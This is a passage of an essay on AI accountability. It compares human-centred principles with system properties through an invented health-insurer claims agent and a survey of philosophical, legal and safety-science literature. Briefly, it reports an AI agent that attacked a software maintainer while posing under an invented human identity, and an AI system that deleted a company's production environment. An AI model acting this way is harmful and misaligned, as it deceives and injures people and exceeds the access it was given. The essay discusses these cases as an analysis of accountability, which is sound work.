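# Whether AI Accountability Should Centre on Human-Centred Principles or on System Properties

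## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI accountability concerns who must answer when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, to whom, and what may happen to them. Lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration approach it in two ways. Some start from human-centred principles, norms holding that people and their organisations stay answerable for what AI systems do and must respect human rights, interests and control. Others start from system properties, features that can be specified or tested, such as how reliable the system is, how much it does without human instruction, and whether it keeps records from which an investigator could reconstruct who decided what. Under both approaches, the same people are often accountable. Identifying where the approaches differ requires clear definitions, because "accountability", "responsibility"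 and "system" each have several meanings in this literature.

In an invented case, a health insurer buys an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools without a human instruction for each step. The agent reads medical claims, looks up the policy and the patient's file, and recommends which claims to refuse. It recommends 600 denials a day, and one employee approves each of them. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 48 seconds per claim. On one day, thirty of the 600 denials are wrong. One of the thirty patients goes without treatment and suffers an injury that the treatment would have prevented.

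Who should answer to him, and for what? The employee signed the denial. Her manager decided that one reviewer was enough. The insurer chose to handle claims this way and presumably saved money. The developer sold an agent that gets one denial in twenty wrong, and may or may not have told the insurer. The agent itself got the claim wrong, in the ordinary sense of the words. Each would be answering for something different. The field calls the company that built the agent the developer, the insurer the deployer, and the employee the overseer, meaning the person whose job is to watch or approve what the system does.

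### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) needed a concept narrow enough to test empirically whether the European Union has accountability deficits. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can question the actor, judge the conduct and impose consequences.

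In the insurance case, several people or bodies could be the actor. Outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what inside a large organisation, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to get round it. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, as a court does when the patient sues the insurer. It can start with the chief executive and leave her to deal with her own staff. It can pick any member of the claims department and make that person answer for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by what he or she did. Bovens thinks this last strategy is morally the most adequate, but it also requires the most evidence.

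The forum is whoever the actor owes an account to, such as a court or an insurance regulator. If the employee is a nurse, her employer is also a forum, and a professional tribunal may be too. Forums apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The tribunal would ask whether a competent nurse signs a denial after 48 seconds. The nurse did keep up, and her employer might ask only about that.

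An explanation in this sense is one the actor must give to a particular forum. The insurer has to explain how it reached the denial and justify doing it that way; a press release about its commitment to patients would not count. The forum must then be able to ask further questions and pass judgement. The last element is consequences, which may be formal, like damages or a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen often have no power to punish but still secure redress.

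Because the definition describes a relationship, it discourages treating accountability as a fixed quantity that must end up somewhere. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) applies this point to automated decisions, arguing that accountability is not "a substance that simply remains with the human after automation". In each case, one has to ask who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences.

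Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi answer these questions for AI in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat accountability as answerability and name three conditions it requires. Each side must recognise the other's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the actor, and the arrangement must limit the power delegated to the actor. They then give the relationship seven features, which the table describes for two of the relationships in the insurance case.

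| Feature | The insurer answers to the patient | The developer answers to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Decisions on medical claims | Supply of software for those decisions |
| Range (about what?) | Staffing, monitoring, appeals | Design, training, testing |
| Actor (who?) | The insurer | The developer |
| Forum (to whom?) | The patient, then a court | The insurer, then a court |
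| Standard (according to what?) | Policy terms, insurance law, fairness | The contract, promised accuracy |
| Process (how?) | Appeal, lawsuit | Audit of logs and test results |
| Implications (what follows?) | Treatment, compensation | Repair, refund, end of the contract |

The thirty wrong denials are evidence about how the insurer treats its customers, which matters between patient and insurer, and about the developer's product, which matters between insurer and developer. A good part of the dispute over principles and properties comes from writers who generalise from only one of these relationships.

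### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Moral responsibility is the link between an agent and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share three conditions: the person's action helped cause the outcome, she could know and consider the likely consequences, and she was free to act otherwise. The employee meets the causal condition because the denial would not have gone out without her approval. It is doubtful that she meets the other two, since she could learn very little about a claim in 48 seconds and perhaps could not slow down without losing her job.

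The employee may still owe an account. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, explain why. If you suddenly slap someone in the face during a conversation, she may fairly ask why you did it, even if it turns out that you had a seizure and could not help it. She needs only a reasonable suspicion that you were in control to demand an account, but you must actually have been in control for her to blame you. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly holds that people who direct AI agents owe an answer first and are open to blame only if that answer fails. So the patient can reasonably demand an explanation from the employee and, having heard about the 48 seconds, turn to the employee's manager. If every person in the chain has such an excuse, the case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions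 of responsibility.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Some legal rules require fault, which is a person's failure to take due care. Others require a defect in a product, and under strict liability the claimant need not prove fault. Liability also differs from accountability. If the insurer pays the injured patient a settlement and admits nothing, he has been compensated, but no forum has heard why the denial happened, and the other 29 wrong denials from that day may still stand.

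Transparency is easier to confuse with accountability, since people often use the words interchangeably. If the insurer published every step the agent took on every claim, Bovens would call this only a useful precondition for accountability, because disclosure to the public does not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. Readers might also disagree about what the record means. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, recalls that when Reddit released the code of its content-moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Even a record that everyone understands may not identify anyone to hold accountable. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identification in China, notes that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and "still have no defendant".

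Responsibility can also look backward or forward in time. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who caused a past event, who deserves blame for it, and who should pay. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens. Van de Poel and Sand, drawing on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, say that the responsible person satisfies herself that some process will produce the result, checks from time to time that the process still works, and steps in when it does not. The insurer's head of claims has this kind of obligation to see that claims are decided correctly. She can meet it without deciding any claims herself, for instance by sampling denials each week and halting the agent when errors rise. If she did all this and the patient was still injured, she fulfilled her forward-looking responsibility. If nobody sampled anything, a forum should ask her about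 the missing check first.

### Whether people or systems are accountable

Lechterman finds that writers on AI disagree about what kind of thing can be accountable, and seldom notice that they disagree. Some presume that accountability is a quality of the people who design and deploy AI, and he cites Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on accountability in a computerised society. Others treat it as a quality of the systems themselves, and he cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. They hold that an AI system, like an animal, lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires, but that people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Nissenbaum also separates accountability from responsibility, but she concludes that a person can be accountable for what her subordinate, pet or machine did, even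 if she is not responsible for it.

Some people who call an AI system accountable are describing its qualities, not proposing to blame it for harm. Lechterman distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a standing readiness to accept scrutiny and put failures right, from the accountability that comes with blame for a past event and the accountability that an employee owes an employer. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) similarly distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and warns that scholars who confuse the two make little progress in their debates. An engineer who calls a claims agent "accountable" usually means it in the virtue sense, that the agent logs its steps, can reproduce a decision and lets a reviewer intervene. Novelli and colleagues allow for both uses. They write that the question before any harm occurs is what an accountable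 AI should look like, and the question afterwards is how to hold the AI, or the use of it, to account.

Lechterman identifies a limit that applies to both camps. Accountability is a way to verify that someone complied with a standard, but it cannot supply the standard. A functionary who faithfully carries out the orders of a genocidal regime is, in many respects, highly accountable. If the insurer's only standard is cost per claim, even the most careful reporting on the agent will show no problem.

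### The AI system and the sociotechnical system

The word "system" can refer to two things here. The AI system in the insurance case is the agent, which consists of the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. The sociotechnical system also includes the employee, her quota, the contract with the developer, the appeals desk and the law that applies to all of them. Novelli and colleagues trace the idea of a sociotechnical system to studies of factory work at the Tavistock Institute in the 1960s, and argue that one cannot separate the parts and assign each its own share of the outcome.

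The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is the standard example in computing. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors among the causes, alongside inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up on accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Inspecting the software alone would have found only some of these problems.

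In the insurance case, the error rate of one in twenty is a property of the agent, at least for this insurer's mix of claims. The 48 seconds the reviewer has for each claim are a property of the whole arrangement, because ten reviewers working with the same agent would have eight minutes each. Someone at the insurer decided to use one reviewer, so a forum can describe the 48 seconds as a system property or as human conduct. Writers who count features of the whole arrangement as system properties are therefore closer to the human-centred camp than their vocabulary suggests.

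### Three things that "centre on system properties" can mean

The mildest version of the claim is that system properties supply the standard by which a forum judges people's conduct. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, reviewed 67 articles from several disciplines and found "system properties" in this supporting role. They describe auditability, transparency, explainability and simplicity as facilitators of an accountability process, and conclude that a single property may be necessary but is rarely sufficient. This version is compatible with human-centred principles and arguably completes them. The principle that a developer must take care does not specify how much testing is enough, or what error rate a careful developer would accept in software that decides on medical treatment. A principle is still needed to establish who should have done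 something about a given error rate.

A stronger claim is that a system's properties trigger duties, so that someone acquires a new obligation once the system has a certain feature. Novelli and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act in roughly this way, since what providers must do depends on their system's risk level. The obligations still fall on people and companies, so this is compatible with human-centred principles as long as the properties add to human duties. For example, the 2024 review reports the view that the more inscrutable a company makes its algorithm, the more accountable the company is. The two approaches conflict when a rule reduces human duties, as it would if it excused the insurer because its agent was highly autonomous or scored below some threshold of danger. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) takes the human-centred side, arguing that when a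 system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal that a person gave it, that person's responsibility for specifying the goal deepens. Nobody at the insurer intended this patient's denial, but the insurer chose to run a process in which wrong denials were foreseeable.

The most radical claim is that the system itself should be the accountable party, though its defenders want different things. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends developing ways to hold "the AI itself accountable, or an entity associated with it", such as an owner if one can be found, partly because an AI system might keep operating after its owner is gone. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents that can give and demand accounts, mainly so that the wider system learns from its failures. They imagine robots delivering supplies after an earthquake. One arrives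 hours late, and the human operator questions it. The robot explains that it hit an unmapped obstacle and that its rules forbade it to request a new aerial survey while its map was less than a day old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and orders more frequent mapping, postponing maintenance of the mapping drones to make time for it. Several drones fail days later, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician.

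Other authors shift between holding the system accountable and holding the people behind it accountable. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, complains that people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it, which sounds as though the AI itself should be held accountable. In the mechanism he describes, however, the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI, and his examples are developers, companies and policymakers.

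We can test the radical claim by applying Bovens's definition to the insurance agent. The agent can produce an explanation, and a forum can question it, but it is much harder to say what consequences the agent could face. The insurer can retrain or delete it, which may well prevent the next error, but the insurer or the developer bears the cost, and an agent that owns nothing cannot compensate the patient. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *No One to Blame* that accountability is a status institutions confer on actors whom they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences. In their view, an AI system lacks the capacities this status requires, since nobody can sue or imprison it and it feels no remorse.

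Human-centred principles allow an agent to give an account alongside the people who deploy it, as in the earthquake example, but not to answer in their place. They are harder to apply when no person can be identified. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project after he rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the agent was the only identifiable actor. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to the whole configuration of actors, technology and institutions, and conclude that no effort will produce accountability until that configuration changes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes one possible kind of change, a reliable path from an agent's action to a definite legal principal,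 the person or company on whose behalf it acts. This path is a system property whose purpose is to find someone who can answer for the action.

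## The argument for human-centred principles

Governments have endorsed human-centred principles for AI in two international texts. One is *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. It states that "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". AI actors are the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI, and what each is accountable for depends on its role, the context and the state of the art. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, and should manage risks throughout the system's life.

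Under this principle, the developer of the claims agent answers for an error rate of one in twenty, and the insurer answers for assigning one reviewer to 600 denials. The phrase about the state of the art gives the developer a possible defence if no competitor's agent does better. The principle also lacks part of what Bovens means by accountability. The OECD says the word implies an expectation that guides an organisation's conduct, lets it explain its reasons and requires it to do better after a bad outcome. The OECD mentions audits and inquiries but does not specify who may inquire or what should happen after a poor answer.

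UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is more explicit in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It asks member states to ensure that responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life can be attributed "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" appears to exclude a new kind of legal person for AI. UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes cede control to an AI system because it does the job better, but it treats this as a human decision and holds that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It also describes something close to a forum, which the injured patient needed before he went without treatment. When a decision affects someone's rights or freedoms, that person should be able to learn the reasons and make submissions to a designated staff member who can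 review and correct the decision.

Both organisations ask for traceability in their texts, neither of which binds companies. Even texts that put people first therefore rely on a system property in a supporting role.

Human-centred AI, a related tradition among designers, is mainly about control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that an AI system may be a collaborator as well as a tool, as long as humans keep leadership and ultimate authority over it. He reports that critics distrust even this limited talk of teamwork because it may weaken human oversight. However, authority and accountability can be separate. The insurer bears some responsibility because it had full authority over its agent all day and hardly used it.

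### The argument in four steps

The OECD and UNESCO mostly assert their principles. Philosophers and computer scientists have supplied the argument for them, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To be accountable, an actor must be able to give reasons for its conduct, be moved by criticism of it, and bear sanctions.
2. AI systems cannot do these things.
3. What AI systems do results from human choices about training, permissions and deployment.
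4. So people and their organisations must answer for what AI systems do.

The argument depends on the claim about human choices more than it may seem to. A machine's inability to answer for a harm does not show that a person should, since nobody answers for an earthquake. A claims agent differs from an earthquake because people built it, gave it access to medical files and put it to work, and we ordinarily expect people to answer for the foreseeable results of what they start. A critic can therefore attack the argument by showing that an AI system can answer for itself, or that its behaviour no longer follows from anyone's choices.

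### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

Some philosophers argue that machines cannot be accountable because they are not conscious. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* holds that it is rational to praise, censure or punish only beings that can feel states like pride and shame. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are a functional version of the zombie in philosophy of mind, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. Algorithms can affect people as a moral agent would, but so can a hurricane, and she concludes that algorithms are not moral agents.

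Corporations are a problem for this argument. Courts and regulators regularly hold insurance companies to account, even though an insurance company feels no shame. If only conscious beings can be accountable, then either the insurer cannot be accountable or its accountability is shorthand for that of its staff. In either case, Bovens's first solution to the problem of many hands, which is to hold the organisation itself to account, could not be taken literally.

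Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of consciousness altogether. They propose a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether it counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At that level, the thing must meet three criteria:

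- It is interactive, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, so that it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality then becomes a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold for the claims agent is that it never recommends refusing treatment that the policy covers. A single wrong denial would then make the agent evil, and it has made thirty in a day. Calling it evil in this sense does not blame it, and Floridi and Sanders ask only that people can correct or delete the agent. They also compare artificial agents with organisations, which they say can play the role of moral agents too.

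The comparison with organisations helps them less than it appears to. The insurer can be held to account without being conscious because its directors can give reasons, its managers can respond to criticism by hiring more reviewers, and its assets can pay for the patient's injury. Without those people and assets, the insurer would be a set of written procedures, and a forum could not hold it to account any more than it could the claims agent. The corporate example does show that an accountable actor need not be conscious, but the actor must still be able to explain, change and pay, and the agent cannot do all three alone.

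The agent falls less far short of being accountable than it would have in 2004. An AI agent today can give a fluent reason for a denial and revise its recommendation when a reviewer objects, so it can appear to respond to criticism. But the reason it gives may not be what produced the denial, and the revision may not outlast the conversation unless someone has given the agent a memory or changes its instructions. Sanctions remain the harder part, because deleting the agent doesn't hold it to account, just as replacing a worn brake pad doesn't hold the pad to account.

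Floridi and Sanders could accept all of this, since by accountability in a machine they mean correction. To that extent the dispute is about what "accountability" means, but it affects people if someone infers that correcting the agent settles what the insurer owes. Lechterman offers a useful comparison with the World Bank, which is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A claims agent could likewise log every step for the insurer and accept every correction without telling the patient anything. Lechterman also notes the opposite worry, that an AI system which escapes the control of its own designers and operators cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else. The insurer therefore needs a correctable agent in order to answer to the patient.

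### Moral entities but not moral agents

The philosopher Deborah Johnson accepts that computers matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. *Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) starts from five conditions that philosophers traditionally set for an action. There must be an agent with mental states, including an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, the mental state must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed.

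Johnson thinks computers meet all of these requirements except having mental states and an intending to act. When the claims agent recommends a denial, a change inside the computer causes text to appear on a screen, and a patient suffers, but on her account there is no intending. She illustrates the idea with two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. Their beliefs and desires are identical, so the difference must lie in John's intending to act, which Johnson says comes from his freedom.

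This is the weaker half of her case. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some point out that learning systems may also be non-deterministic, and she replies that we have no way of knowing whether they are so in the same way as humans. That reply supports suspending judgement about whether computers can be independent moral agents, rather than her conclusion that they never can be. Anyone who thinks that human choices are determined will also reject the test from the start.

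Johnson's other argument does not depend on a theory of freedom. Floridi and Sanders allow the observer to choose whichever level of abstraction suits the purpose. Johnson answers that levels separating the machine from the people who design and use it are wrong for this purpose. An observer who looks only at the medical files going in and the denials coming out will conclude that the claims agent acts by itself, because they have left out the contract, the quota and the employee. Johnson calls such a separation a thought experiment, because real computers work in particular places for particular people. She uses "technology" to mean the whole sociotechnical system.

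Johnson's main example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody operated the mine at that moment. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under a child's weight. She says an artefact has an intentionality of its own, in the limited sense that its makers have set it up to respond in a certain way to a certain input. When it does so, designer, artefact and user have acted together. She extends the analysis to a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns better methods as it goes. She replies to the objection that such a program is unpredictable by saying that people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk.

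Johnson wants forums to evaluate all three, including the artefact. A landmine that cannot tell a soldier from a child is worse than one that disarms itself after a year, no matter who laid it. Her argument therefore keeps responsibility with people but also gives them a reason to examine the machine closely. It does not support human-centred writers who treat the technology as a neutral tool.

### Whether human choices explain what AI systems do

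The word "autonomous" makes it easy to overlook the people behind an AI system. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) separate two of its meanings. Computer scientists say a system has operational autonomy if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Moral autonomy, which philosophers take from Kant, is a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law and act on principles it has endorsed on reflection. The claims agent, like every AI agent, has operational autonomy. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system has moral autonomy, and that treating one kind of autonomy as the other is a category mistake, like asking whether one number is heavier than another.

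Medsker and Virmani think the mistake has practical consequences. If the insurer tells the patient that its agent refused his claim autonomously, this sounds like an explanation and may end the conversation before anyone asks about the 48 seconds. Their example is an AI system that deletes a company's production environment, the live systems its business runs on. People had defined the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment that led to the deletion.

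The distinction rules out the excuse that the system made the decision, but it does not prove that a person chose the harmful result. Medsker and Virmani write that what looks like a system deciding is always the product of objectives, constraints and possible actions that people chose. They also write that an agent's actions emerge from data, objectives, architecture and live inputs in ways that no individual fully controls. These claims are consistent only if the first is about the conditions under which the agent works. Nobody chose this patient's denial, but someone at the insurer chose to have one reviewer, which is enough to require the insurer to explain itself. It may not be enough to blame any particular employee, especially if the agent did something that no one could have predicted.

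Tracing an outcome to human choices also doesn't guarantee that a forum will identify the right person. According to Medsker and Virmani, systems sold as autonomous typically depend on people whom customers never see, such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts, and these workers can be exposed to liability. The employee who approves 600 denials a day is in a similar position. Her signature is the most visible human act in the process, but she had less say over the process than almost anyone else involved.

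### Four barriers to human accountability

Computing had this problem long before AI agents. In her 1996 article, Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding in computerised societies and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates these barriers and applies them to machine learning. All four could arise in the insurance case.

- **Many hands.** This is the problem that Bovens's four strategies address. The developer's engineers, the insurer's managers and the employee can each point to the others.
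- **Bugs.** Developers shrug off responsibility by suggesting that errors in software are unavoidable. The developer tells the insurer that every model makes mistakes.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. The insurer's call centre tells the patient that the system refused his claim.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies keep the rights to their software and disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of service. The developer's licence excludes damages for wrong recommendations.

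Nissenbaum concluded that people should reverse the decline of human accountability for computers rather than look for a substitute. She traced the barriers to assumptions about computing and to the circumstances in which people produce it, and both can change. For example, a court can refuse to enforce a disclaimer, and a regulator can ask whether ordinary testing would have caught a particular bug. According to *Therac-25*, a case study of the radiation machine from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, she reasoned that a community may expect its members to stand behind the quality of their work. The community relies on them to do so and suffers when they can avoid it. After the Therac-25 accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

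Nissenbaum's reasoning works better for some barriers than for others. Bugs, scapegoating and disclaimers are largely excuses, which a forum can reject. But the problem of many hands can be real. If forty people each made a small, reasonable decision, a stricter forum will not find a culprit among them. It can still hold the organisation to account, as Bovens suggests, and the argument's conclusion allows this because it names organisations as well as people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* credits changes in professional practice, management and civil law with some progress in the 25 years after Nissenbaum wrote, but describes the effort to restore accountability as incomplete.

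### Whether principles change what people do

Someone can accept the argument for human-centred principles and still doubt that writing them down achieves anything. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-developed case for this doubt. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers found that many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine's principles do shape how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt argues that this is because of four things that AI development lacks.

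Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe their principal fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt mentions insurance as a field where the aims of developers, users and affected people may diverge. They do diverge in the invented case, because a wrong denial saves the insurer money. He concedes that hospitals also worry about costs, but they do so within strict rules that protect patients.

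Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, and later standards often followed scandals, as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, have no licensing scheme and may never learn how their decisions affected people. Research on other professions has found that people behave less ethically when their potential victims are far away.

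Doctors also have proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies work out what respect for a patient requires in a given case. AI developers mostly have only the principles themselves. Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, one that people can sincerely interpret in conflicting ways. An insurer might call its claims process fair because it applies the same rules to everybody, while a patient might call it unfair because sick people have no time to appeal. If both sign a statement in favour of fairness, they still disagree, but their disagreement is harder to see. Finally, Mittelstadt finds that AI development lacks robust legal and professional mechanisms for holding developers to account.

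### The experiment with the ACM code

An experiment with software developers seems to support him. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it is, with 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

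All participants then read eleven short dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Most were based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among students or among professionals. The result held when they excluded students who had barely looked at the code.

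One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen a code of ethics, 21 said they would build test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes the experiment to show that such codes have almost no effect. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more. On the dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option. A real 12-point effect would matter a good deal, but this sample is too small to distinguish it from chance. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited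 and that they measured only what people said they would do. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. In other fields, several similar studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

The experiment shows that giving developers a page of principles does not dramatically change their answers. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct also fail for conceptual reasons, because they cannot guide an engineer who is unsure what to do in a particular situation.

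Later evidence comes from *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), which examined 40,079 files of instructions that programmers had written for coding agents, taken from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Statements related to ethics appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects, most often about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. Principles had evidently reached working software, but in a narrow form. Accountability mostly meant that the agent should stop for human approval, and less often that anyone should review its output. In the sample of 702 passages that the researchers read closely, fairness mainly meant accessibility and translation, and no passage dealt with discrimination. The rules mostly concerned people in the development team, with little about users or the wider public. The insurer's arrangement would satisfy most of these rules, since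 its agent stops for approval 600 times a day. The study did not test whether the instructions changed what agents or people did.

### Principles with institutions behind them

Defenders of human-centred principles can reply that all this evidence concerns principles without accountability. The participants in the ACM experiment had a standard, but no one would question their answers and they would face no consequences for choosing badly. The experiment therefore lacked the forum and the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability. A code may also have its main effect later, when a forum uses it to judge an engineer's conduct, whether or not the engineer had it in mind at the time.

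Mittelstadt's comparison supports this reply more than it first appears to. He notes that even in medicine, clinicians rarely cite high-level principles when they decide a case, because institutional policies already contain them. He objects to relying on principles alone, but adds that one could call the principled approach a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and data subjects.

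In the Dieselgate scandal, according to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They seem to have known that it was wrong, but they lacked a safe way to tell someone with power over the company. UNESCO's request for whistle-blower protection may therefore matter more than its loftier passages. By 2017 the scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion. When the researchers asked students in the experiment whether they recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the scandal. None of the 19 was willing to build the cheating software, a significant difference from the other students. This is weak evidence, because those students may have been more conscientious to begin with. It is still the only sign in the study of something that affected a decision, and it involved a company that had faced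 consequences for its conduct.

Relying on institutions is difficult because they are slow. Medicine took generations to build its boards and committees, while AI companies release new agents every few months. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that the ACM's Technology Policy Council examined the rules for AI agents in 2026. The council found that neither the White House's policy framework nor new guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies fully resolves who is accountable for them.

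A forum can start some of this work before a mature professional ethics exists. Lechterman argues that formal accountability mechanisms can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing while people still disagree about norms. For example, an insurance regulator without a settled theory of fairness can still ask why one employee approved 600 denials in a day.

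## The argument for system properties

Suppose the regulator does ask, and the insurer responds by dismissing the employee. Her replacement uses the same agent and still has 48 seconds for each of 600 recommendations, and about thirty denials are wrong again. Writers who would centre accountability on system properties worry that a forum can find a culprit in this way while the harm continues. Their main evidence comes from safety science, the study of accidents in places such as hospitals, aircraft and chemical plants.

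### The person approach and the system approach

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), described two ways of dealing with mistakes in medicine. One, the person approach, is to blame a mistake on the nurse's or surgeon's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and to respond with measures such as retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. The other, the system approach, is to expect mistakes even in the best organisations, and to find out why the organisation's defences failed to stop a particular one.

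Reason compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. An alarm, a second signature and a written procedure each have holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an unreliable alarm, which result from decisions by designers and managers and may cause no harm for years. In the insurance case, approving a wrong denial is an active failure and the quota is a latent condition.

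According to Reason, specific active failures are often hard to foresee, but an organisation can find and fix latent conditions before anyone is harmed. Nobody could have known which denial would injure a patient, but it was foreseeable that a reviewer with 600 cases in eight hours, or 48 seconds for each, would miss some harmful denials.

Reason thinks the person approach survives partly because blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient. It also suits managers, who have an interest in separating a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility. But frightened workers stop reporting mistakes, so the organisation never learns where its errors cluster. Reason cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. That figure comes from one industry in the 1990s and may not apply to software. It also describes hands-on work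 and doesn't measure how much blame belonged to the managers who planned that work.

### Accidents in which every part works

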